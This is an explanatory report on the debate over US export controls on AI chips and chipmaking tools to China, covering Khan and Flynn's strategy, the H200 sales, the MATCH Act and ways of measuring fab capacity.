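| All fabs in China, sparing foreign-owned ones | Transistors (quality-adjusted) | 6.1% | 3.3% |

Chinese firms would keep about 70% of their share of the world's wafers but only about 7% of their share of its transistors. They would still make simple chips in large numbers but almost no advanced ones.

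The projection simply removes all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below and recounts what is left. It assumes that Chinese firms could neither replace their existing machines nor keep them in repair. It does not model how the firms would respond or give a date by which the machines would wear out.

The argument therefore depends most on the premise about Chinese toolmakers. If only part of the demand for chips moved abroad, ASML and Applied Materials would lose money, but China would still depend on imports. If the frontier had room for a few more fabs, the danger of displacement would be smaller, but the controls would work just as well. But if Chinese firms can build adequate tools, an embargo gives them a protected home market, and no foreign supplier will be able to stop the fabs they equip.

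The 2% market share is weak evidence on this question because it measures what Chinese toolmakers could sell when Chinese fabs were free to buy better machines from abroad. Those fabs would be far less choosy if they had no alternative. Flynn noted that the export controls of the time had not led China to replace foreign tools on a large scale, and thought this was probably because doing so was difficult and expensive. But governments usually granted licences for tools a generation or two behind the frontier, so Chinese fabs had little reason to try.

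### Why they would keep selling chips

Flynn argued that controls on chips would backfire if China could still buy the tools to make its own. His example is the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for the machine, its builders used a Chinese design, the SW26010. Within eighteen months the TaihuLight ranked first in the world, and it held that rank for two years. The Chinese industry gained experience, along with hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. Flynn added that a Chinese fab may have made the processors with imported tools, which it could buy under an American programme for trusted customers.

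Khan and Flynn therefore thought that controls on chips might be inadvisable until tool controls had limited China's capacity. In the meantime, the supplier countries would sell to ordinary businesses but restrict dangerous buyers and uses. An end-user control might ban sales to the Chinese military, while an end-use control might ban sales to any Chinese entity that uses chips in weapons. In a later CSET brief, Khan adds cryptography, the design of nuclear weapons and AI-enabled surveillance to the uses that governments should watch, and says they should "broadly permit" exports for peaceful commercial purposes.

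Under this strategy, China's dependence makes the limits enforceable. While China can't make advanced chips or buy them elsewhere, it has a lot to lose if its suppliers catch it breaking the terms. The supplier countries would also keep bargaining power in other disputes, as long as they kept selling to China.

In 2020, CSET recommended that the next presidential administration combine controls on tools with end-use controls on AI chips. The Biden administration tightened the controls on tools but went much further on chips than CSET had recommended.

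### The largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the new rules. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

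Sullivan also said that the restrictions the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. To him, this showed that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep technology from it.

Keeping China dependent on foreign chips is a different aim from keeping the largest possible lead over it in AI. China would remain dependent however many advanced chips it bought, as long as it couldn't make them itself. But a government that wants the largest possible lead has to care about every advanced chip China owns, including those in an online retailer's data centre, because the retailer could use them to train a powerful model.

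The American government disclosed the chip restrictions first, in letters to Nvidia and AMD in early September. Critics objected that Chinese customers would now buy Chinese chips, which would give Chinese designers the scale they had lacked. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, Allen accepted this reasoning but thought it applied only to an incomplete policy. He pointed out that the October rules also closed the other routes to advanced chips by restricting access to advanced tools, foreign foundries, American design software, and the American components that Chinese firms could use to build their own tools.

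Khan and Flynn's most important premise was that Chinese toolmakers would fail, mainly because the work is so hard. The October rules made the work harder by restricting components, in an attempt to make that premise come true.

Allen and Flynn therefore agree that withholding chips alone would be a mistake, but they disagree about whether to sell chips once China cannot get the tools. Allen argues against selling them. He says the leaders of both countries believe AI will be central to military and economic power. Training and running AI models takes a great deal of computing power, and the United States could limit China's supply by withholding chips. The Biden administration also intended to keep the performance thresholds fixed, so China would fall further behind as chips elsewhere improved.

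Allen went further in his 2025 testimony, saying that without the chip controls it was possible and "perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be in China rather than the United States. Nobody can check that claim, but he supported it with statements by two Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. Both men were well placed to know what was limiting their own companies, but their statements are weak evidence of where the largest cluster would have been.

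How much these controls matter depends on how valuable a lead in AI is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that, without a clear path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), strict controls may not work while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Sullivan, who saw no such trade-off, called President Trump's December 2025 decision to approve sales of the H200 "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage.

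### Tools again in 2026

Supporters of withholding both products have turned their attention back to tools because withholding tools has a longer-lasting effect. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) explains that AI chips wear out or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so withholding them limits what Chinese companies have now, while withholding tools limits what Chinese fabs can make for years to come. The need for replacements is also an argument for Khan and Flynn's strategy, since suppliers can influence a customer that has to come back every few years.

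The sponsors of the MATCH Act make a similar case. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast said that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. Senator Andy Kim said that controlling advanced chips remained critical, but that the United States also had to keep China from gaining the means to produce them. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, his co-sponsor Pete Ricketts also complained that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their rivals in allied countries, which "puts American companies last".

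As introduced in April 2026, the bill would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to the whole of China, for older chips as well as advanced ones. Khan and Flynn proposed a similar limit in 2020. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) also call for a country-wide presumption of denial. They expect the several hundred DUV machines already in China to be capable of printing millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Because a ban on new sales would leave those machines running, the report also recommends barring foreign firms from servicing them.

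Khan, who had since worked on technology at the National Security Council, endorsed the MATCH Act and called controls on tools the foundation of America's technology strategy towards China. The bill deals with tools, so people can support it whether or not they favour selling chips to China, and his endorsement doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about selling them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's testimony *Export Control Loopholes* argues that the United States set out to deny China the most advanced AI chips but failed to deny it the machines that make them. If so, American policy drifted towards the combination of strict chip controls and incomplete tool controls that Flynn had warned against in 2020.

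Closing those gaps requires help from the Netherlands and Japan. According to CNAS, the allies resent being asked to give up Chinese revenue while American firms can still sell China some AI chips. It concludes that Washington will have to tighten its own chip controls to win their full support. Khan and Flynn's strategy would make this disparity worse, because Nvidia would keep its Chinese customers while ASML lost many of its own. American toolmakers would also lose sales, which might reduce the resentment, though probably not by much within the Dutch government.

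### Would chip sales slow China's self-reliance?

Flynn's argument for selling chips assumes that Chinese companies invest in replacements mainly when they can't buy the original. Allen thinks that no American policy could persuade China to give up its aim of replacing American technology. He argues that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them as fast as possible and keep funding its own shipyards.

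The dates support him. China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, and published its plan to replace imported chips, *Made in China 2025*, the following year. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says that reducing dependence on foreign suppliers of chipmaking tools was also official policy before April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and began the present era of chip controls. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American export controls to spur it on.

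But the ZTE case also shows that controls can strengthen China's motive to replace American technology. Allen reports that YMTC, the flash-memory maker, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so Allen concludes that fear of future controls was enough. He is right, but YMTC had good reason for that fear after what had happened to ZTE. Allen concedes that controls increased China's desire for its own tools and argues only that wanting them does not make China able to build them.

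The effect of chip sales therefore depends on what limits Chinese production. If Chinese fabs can expand freely, each order Nvidia wins may be one that Huawei would have won and used to pay for its next design. If fabs or memory makers are already producing all they can, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and an imported chip adds to China's computing power without reducing the number of chips Huawei sells, though it might lower Huawei's prices.

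The second situation looks closer to that of 2026, at least by one set of estimates. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts China's domestic output for the year at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The H200 rule would let China buy up to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The output figure is an average of two forecasts, and the lower one assumes that Huawei will use all the high-bandwidth memory it can get.

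AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's 910C. The lower forecast of domestic output, 300,000 910Cs, therefore equals roughly 230,000 H200s. The higher forecast, 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a stronger Huawei chip, equals about 560,000. The ceiling on imports is between 1.6 and 4 times these forecasts. If buyers used the whole allowance, imports would be a large addition to Chinese AI even at the low end of that range.

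This weakens the case for selling chips in the circumstances Khan and Flynn hoped to create. As they said, their argument about substitution applies only until tool controls have cut China's capacity. After that, the case for selling depends on the influence the supplier countries would gain from having China as a customer.

Chip sales would also need a willing customer. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes a disagreement among Chinese commentators over whether to buy H200s, which would speed up Chinese AI but somewhat weaken the country's self-reliance. Beijing can turn away foreign chips to protect Huawei's market, so an American offer of chips can't by itself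 stop China from substituting its own.

### Can suppliers control how China uses the chips?

In 2015, the American government tried a narrow end-user control of the kind Khan and Flynn favour. It stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including one at the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university used them to build world-leading supercomputers. In Flynn's TaihuLight case, which involved the same family of processors and a similarly narrow restriction, Chinese engineers replaced the chip and still built a supercomputer.

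Purchase records offer more direct evidence of what the military was buying. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. They included 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. Sellers were not supposed to supply known military users, but graphics processors in general needed no licence, so the records don't show how well stricter controls would work. Ninety-seven chips might be useful for designing a weapon, but they would hardly affect the balance of computing power between two countries.

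Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make commercial technology available to the armed forces, would still hinder stricter screening. CNAS cites a CSET study of companies that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The H200 rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen the people who use their chips remotely, but Chinese law requires those companies to assist the military and the security services. CNAS judges the rule's safeguards to be "almost entirely unenforceable".

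A chip that reports its location would show if someone had moved it to a military base, but not who was using it remotely or for what purpose.

Allen offered an older precedent in TIME in November 2022. In 1946, Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, with a licence to make more, after the Soviets promised to use them only in civilian aircraft. The Soviets copied the engine and put it in the MiG-15, which shot down American planes over Korea. The episode shows that such promises can be broken, but it is a closer analogy for selling tools than for selling chips. Soviet factories could make the engine once they had one to study, whereas a Chinese company that takes an H200 apart still needs a fab that can produce it, and Khan and Flynn would deny the company the machines for that fab.

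The United States has the same trouble policing tools, because many of its rules depend on what a particular Chinese fab produces. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* notes that once a machine is in China, visits to check on it require approval. A ban on selling a type of machine to anyone in China requires no visits, which is an advantage of both the 45 nm line and the original MATCH Act.

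A country-wide ban on chips has the same advantage, because enforcement officers have to establish only that a chip went to China, which is easier than finding out who used it and why. Smugglers can still get some chips through, and a weapons laboratory that needs a few dozen will probably find them under either strategy. The ban is better suited to limiting the total that gets through, but it also keeps chips from hospitals, universities and car makers. Khan and Flynn do not explain how the supplier countries would detect forbidden uses. This is the largest gap in their case for selling chips, because the threat to cut off a customer has little force if the customer can hide what it is doing.

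Some analysts would control the number of chips instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that selling millions of H200s could upset the AI race, but that selling them slowly and using each shipment as leverage would do far less harm. CNAS opposes the sales but accepts that the American lead will still grow if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed. A cap would give the United States some of the influence that Khan and Flynn wanted, without anyone having to find out what each chip was for. It would work only as long as Washington kept to it, and BIS can raise the H200 limit at any time.

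## The case for selling chips, and the case against controls

Khan and Flynn favored selling chips to China because they expected controls on chipmaking tools to keep it dependent. Nvidia and some Trump administration officials think chip sales alone can keep China dependent, because developers who build on American chips will find it hard to switch. ASML and the Dutch government object to further controls on tools, and Beijing objects to American controls in general.

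### One step ahead

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on television in July 2025, just after the company announced that they would resume. Quartz quotes him as saying that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips and that the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build". He described the H20 as the fourth-best chip on offer. He hoped to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them.

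This policy requires a moving limit, because Lutnick would release a better chip each time Huawei caught up. The Biden administration had intended to keep the thresholds fixed. The United States was offering the H20 in July 2025 and, by December, the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP.

The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Lutnick's plan largely requires this, since Chinese companies have little reason to buy an American chip worse than Huawei's. Any chip good enough to keep them as customers also gives them more computing power, unless they would otherwise have bought enough Chinese chips to do the same work.

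Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a much fuller case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. He agreed that American companies should get the newest chips first, and the most of them. But he thought it foolish to concede the world's second-largest computing market, where he said half of all AI developers work. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero by October 2025. He told Patel that similar policies had already pushed American telecoms companies out of most of the world.

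Huang also doubts that the controls prevent anything. Patel worried that a Chinese lab with enough chips could train a model that finds weaknesses in American software, then run many copies of it. Huang replied that China already had more than enough computing power for that. He considers China's 7 nm chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. He says China has enough spare electricity to make up for its chips' inefficiency by running more of them.

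Using more electricity can compensate for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them, so this argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions". For comparison, the company is reportedly aiming to make about 750,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

Chip sales might also give Washington influence over Beijing, as Khan and Flynn hoped. In *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, published by RealClearMarkets, University of Baltimore professor Ivan Sascha Sheehan compares this influence to the power of the dollar. Governments hold about 58% of their disclosed foreign reserves in dollars, so the United States can punish a government by cutting off its access to dollar payments. Sheehan would use chip licences similarly, granting some with conditions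 and refusing others, but he warns that the United States will lose this power once China has its own chips.

The H20 offers one test of this idea. Lutnick said that the renewed sales were "linked to a rare earths magnet deal", according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and weapons, and had restricted their export in April 2025. So in return for its chips, the United States got relief from China's own export controls.

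### How software could hold customers

Nvidia's software for programming its chips is called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is called CANN. Most AI developers don't work with either directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, and somebody has to write and tune those kernels for each type of chip. Huang's argument to Patel runs roughly as follows:

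1. Developers want their software to run on as many machines as possible. Several hundred million Nvidia chips are in use, so developers write for CUDA first.
2. Their work adds to the software available for CUDA and exposes its bugs, which makes it more attractive to the next developer.
3. Tuning gets more out of the same chips. Huang says that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's model run 1.5 to 3 times as fast.
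4. A customer that changes to another kind of chip has to redo this work, so most customers stay.
5. Chinese labs publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download. If the labs develop these models on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on Nvidia chips, and companies in India or the Middle East that want to use them will have a reason to buy from Nvidia too.

If the United States cuts off the supply of chips, Chinese labs have to write for Huawei's CANN software. CANN then improves, and the open models that spread abroad run best on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

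Something close to that happened the same month, when DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Ascend chips and CANN, reportedly with help from Huawei's engineers. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model. According to Tom's Hardware, CANN may now have more than four million developers, though far fewer machines run it than run CUDA. But DeepSeek also published V4 in standard formats that work with CUDA-based software, so a company in India can still run it on Nvidia chips.

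Patel objected that Nvidia's biggest customers already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Large labs can afford to write their own kernels. AI models may soon do more of this work, because a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and fast. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of effort and that buyers in poorer countries will want models that run well without that effort.

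Huang is probably right about lock-in for small companies and universities, which have few engineers to spare, but they buy few chips. The Chinese customers that matter most to Nvidia are companies like Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which can pay to switch and have partly done so. If they can move to Huawei, they can also move back, so Nvidia gains less by keeping them than Huang suggests, and the United States loses less if they spend a few years on Huawei's CANN software.

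Patel also brought up Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from overtaking them there. Huang replied that drivers can easily change brands but software developers can't. He cited the x86 and ARM processor designs as technologies that customers find hard to leave.

### Would Huawei lose the sale?

Nvidia can deprive Huawei of customers only if Huawei has chips it can't sell. The estimates in the previous section suggest that Huawei instead struggles to make enough chips. In a reply to the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate that Huawei can meet only 1% to 4% of Chinese demand. That demand presumably includes everything Chinese companies would buy if they could. The market research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to win about half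 of actual sales in the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be much better than Huawei's and yet make no difference to China's computing power. Huang said customers who have no better choice will take the only one they have. His answer explains why they would buy from Huawei, but not where Huawei would get enough chips.

Large Chinese companies want both Chinese and American chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders for Huawei's AI chips, but Huawei's production will probably fall short of demand. The three companies also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that meets the American export limits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The cards have a combined list price of over $35 billion.

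Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, also argues that Beijing will guarantee Huawei's sales whatever the United States does, and will push Nvidia out once Huawei can replace it. And as long as Nvidia can't meet American demand, each chip it makes for China leaves one fewer for American customers. The H200 rule is meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to certify that American buyers have enough.

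The shortage also weakens the claim that Chinese sales pay for American research. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about 4% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which Patel put at $60 billion in April. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that when Nvidia stopped these sales in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. Chinese sales would matter more to Nvidia's research budget if the AI boom ended and the company had chips left over.

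### What Beijing let its companies buy

Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, and officials told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, which cites the Financial Times. TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected* also links the tighter restrictions to his comments. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, so the remark probably prompted a step that officials already favoured.

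In early 2026, Washington required Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. By May, according to Reuters, the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

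Beijing had begun to relent that month, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The total might be under 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts at less than half of what the companies had asked for. The first deliveries followed in August. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

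The permitted chips were for training models. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running models after training. Huawei's current chips suit inference better than training, so this division gives Chinese labs the training chips that Huawei can't yet provide and reserves inference for Huawei. Analysts told Feng that the imports would ease a temporary bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers developed better products.

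The lock-in argument has a serious problem because it assumes that Chinese companies choose their own chips. Beijing can ration imports so that they help Chinese AI without taking many customers from Huawei. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing cares more about creating a market for Chinese chips than about getting Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News.

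Two people told Reuters that by early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, so demand was strong.

The size of the stockpile is less certain. If the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's third quarter had included all 600,000 chips, each chip would have sold for at most $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in another quarter, or the estimate may be too high.

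Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Huang had stepped down the week before, during a scandal over chip smuggling, but he was back by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. President Trump publicly supported him, but senators from both parties were hostile (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had boosted Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

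### How controls might defeat themselves

A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML or Applied Materials has little reason to risk its yield on an untried local machine. An embargo gives it a reason, and the local toolmaker then gets orders, a place to test its machines, and engineers who can tell it what went wrong. Foreign toolmakers improved their machines by working with customers in the same way. Huang says the controls have already "accelerated their chip industry" by forcing Chinese developers to use Chinese chips.

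The H200 case partially tests this argument. When the United States relaxed its controls, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Huawei no longer needed American controls to protect its market. Critics can reply that Beijing would trust American suppliers more if Washington had never cut off their sales, and the repeated reversals on the H20 and H200 can't have helped. The argument hasn't been tested this way for the most advanced chipmaking tools, because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

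ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the MATCH Act's curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill*). The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "way too far".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, have argued that broad controls also hurt American firms. Each generation of technology costs more to develop than the last, and companies pay for that work out of current sales. If they lose their sales in China, they have less to spend on research, and the lead the controls are meant to protect may shrink.

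Khan and Flynn answered that fabs elsewhere would buy the tools that Chinese fabs could not. This may be true of new machines, but ASML can't replace lost servicing work in China the same way, because the machines it would have serviced are already installed there. Servicing and upgrades made up a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025, though only part of that came from China.

Controls can also make suppliers lose customers in other countries. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the remote-access rule of November 2026 could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Data centres with Chinese customers may switch to other chipmakers. Given the backlog Kress described, Nvidia could probably sell the chips to other buyers for now, but data centres that switch might not return.

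Retaliation may do more damage than lost sales, because it can also hurt industries unrelated to chips. If Lutnick's account of the magnet deal is right, China's control of one material helped undo an American chip restriction within about three months. Supporters of controls could take this as a reason to find other sources of magnets, but new mines and factories take years to build.

### China's official position

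The Chinese government says the United States is using national security as a pretext. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington issued the remote-access rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused it of stretching the concept of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. He called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua.

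"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to dealings between others, such as a sale of chips from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule does this. The Dutch government, which has its own controls on exports to China, objects to the same feature of the MATCH Act.

China's commerce ministry said the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from a consensus between the two countries' leaders, undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. It asked for talks but threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). By including "development", the ministry implies that China has a right to advance its technology without American obstruction.

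The appeal to market rules is in tension with Beijing's decision to keep out H200s that Chinese companies wanted to buy. But a government can object to a foreign veto over its purchases and still prefer to buy at home. Neither ministry promised that China would stop replacing foreign chips if the controls ended.

### The Cold War comparison

Senator Elissa Slotkin opposed the H20 sales by asking Lutnick to imagine that President Truman had given the Soviet Union nuclear material to make more and better bombs (Office of Senator Slotkin (2025)). Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium, since both have peaceful and dangerous uses. Huang called this a "lousy analogy" and said that China can make chips itself. The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what Chinese fabs can produce.

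Cold War export controls are a closer comparison. Between 1949 and 1994, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Soviet engineers copied Western chips and computers, including IBM's System/360, but stayed years behind. Supporters of today's controls can count this as a success, but Soviet industry had other handicaps, including central planning and a weak consumer electronics sector, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused.

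Companies and governments in CoCom countries also defied export controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally supplied equipment that the Soviet navy could use to make quieter submarine propellers. In 1982, President Reagan imposed sanctions to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. The MATCH Act would apply similar pressure to makers of chipmaking tools in allied countries.

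China is much harder to isolate than the Soviet Union was. Western chipmakers lost little business by refusing to sell to Moscow, whereas Huang puts China at about 40% of the world's technology industry. Chinese fabs also get practice from making chips for phones, cars and appliances on a scale that Soviet fabs never had. But chipmaking has become far more complex since the Soviet era, and only ASML can supply EUV machines.

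### What the four views disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much commercial harm a country should accept for the sake of security. But the four views also make different factual claims:

| Question | Sell chips, withhold tools | Withhold both | Sell chips to keep developers | Oppose controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can China make advanced chips without foreign tools? | Not for a long time | Not for a long time | It already makes good enough ones | Yes, and an embargo speeds this up |
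| Do American chip sales take customers from Huawei? | Yes, until tool controls limit China's output | Hardly, because Huawei can sell all it makes | Yes | Yes |
| Will Chinese companies keep buying foreign chips? | Yes, while China can't make its own | Only until Beijing can replace them | Yes, because of CUDA | More of them will without controls |
| Would more foreign chips greatly strengthen Chinese AI? | The main danger is military and police use | Yes | No, China has enough computing power | Too little to justify the cost |
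| Do lost Chinese sales reduce suppliers' research? | Perhaps in the near term | Little, because other buyers replace them | Yes | Yes |
| Can governments enforce the controls? | Yes, including limits on how China uses chips | Well enough to limit the total | Only with great difficulty | No, because of evasion, allied resistance and retaliation |

Controls could delay Chinese AI over the next few years and still help Huawei later. Patel was worried about the earlier period, when a modest lead could give American companies time to fix their software before a Chinese lab had a model that could attack it. Huang was thinking about which country's chips the rest of the world would use later on.

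## What capacity figures, factory forecasts and trade data show

China has more chipmaking capacity than any other country and will probably keep that lead in 2027, according to SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026). But analysts usually measure capacity in wafers, so a wafer of simple chips for washing machines counts as much as a wafer of AI processors. Both sides of the argument over export controls can find a figure that suits them, so it helps to know how each is calculated.

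### Wafers, sites and owners

Fab capacity is usually measured in wafers per month, but wafers differ in size. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts the capacity of the world's 200 mm fabs, which mostly make older kinds of chips, at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026. For 300 mm fabs, SEMI's growth forecast in I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028* implies about 9.7 million a month by the end of 2026. The 200 mm fabs therefore account for 45% of the combined capacity by wafer count but only about 27% by silicon area, because a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer.

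Analysts also have to decide whether to count a fab by its owner's nationality or by its location. Khan and Flynn did both, using SEMI data from May 2019. Chinese firms owned 15.2% of the world's capacity, while 22.6% was located in China. The difference came from foreign-owned plants, including some owned by TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel.

Capacity counted by the owner's headquarters is the better guide to what Chinese companies know how to do. A plant's location matters more in a war or a trade cutoff, when Beijing might take over foreign plants in China. It would still need parts and engineers from abroad to keep them running.

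### Counting transistors instead of wafers

To give advanced fabs more weight, Khan and Flynn counted transistors:

Quality-adjusted capacity = wafers per month × transistors per wafer

Suppose two firms each process 100,000 wafers a month. One fits 224 million transistors on each square millimetre, like TSMC's N3P process, and the other fits 113 million, like SMIC's best process. The first firm makes two-thirds of the transistors with half the wafers. The gap is much wider if the second firm mostly makes chips from a decade earlier, as nearly all Chinese firms did in 2019.

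The next table gives Khan and Flynn's results by the owner's headquarters.

| Headquarters | Wafers, all nodes | Transistors, all nodes | Wafers, 16 nm and below | Transistors, 16 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 17.4% | 42.8% | 18.9% | 52.1% |
| South Korea | 25.3% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 24.2% |
| United States | 20.9% | 21.3% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| Japan | 11.6% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| China | 15.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
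| Other | 9.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Taiwanese and Chinese firms had similar shares of the wafers, but the average Taiwanese wafer carried about twelve times as many transistors. China's entire share at 16 nm and below came from SMIC's 14 nm fabs. Including foreign-owned fabs in China raises the country's share of those transistors only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

The weighting relies on some rough assumptions. Many sites make several generations of chips, and Khan and Flynn had no breakdown of each site's output, so they treated every site as if it made only its smallest transistors. They also used the smallest size that a company planned for a site, even if production had not begun. Where two companies from different countries owned a site, they gave each country half.

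Much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was still only planned, so Khan and Flynn thought China's real capacity was probably even lower. The effect on China's share is less clear, because the same assumptions also overstate the capacity of any foreign company that makes old and new chips at one site.

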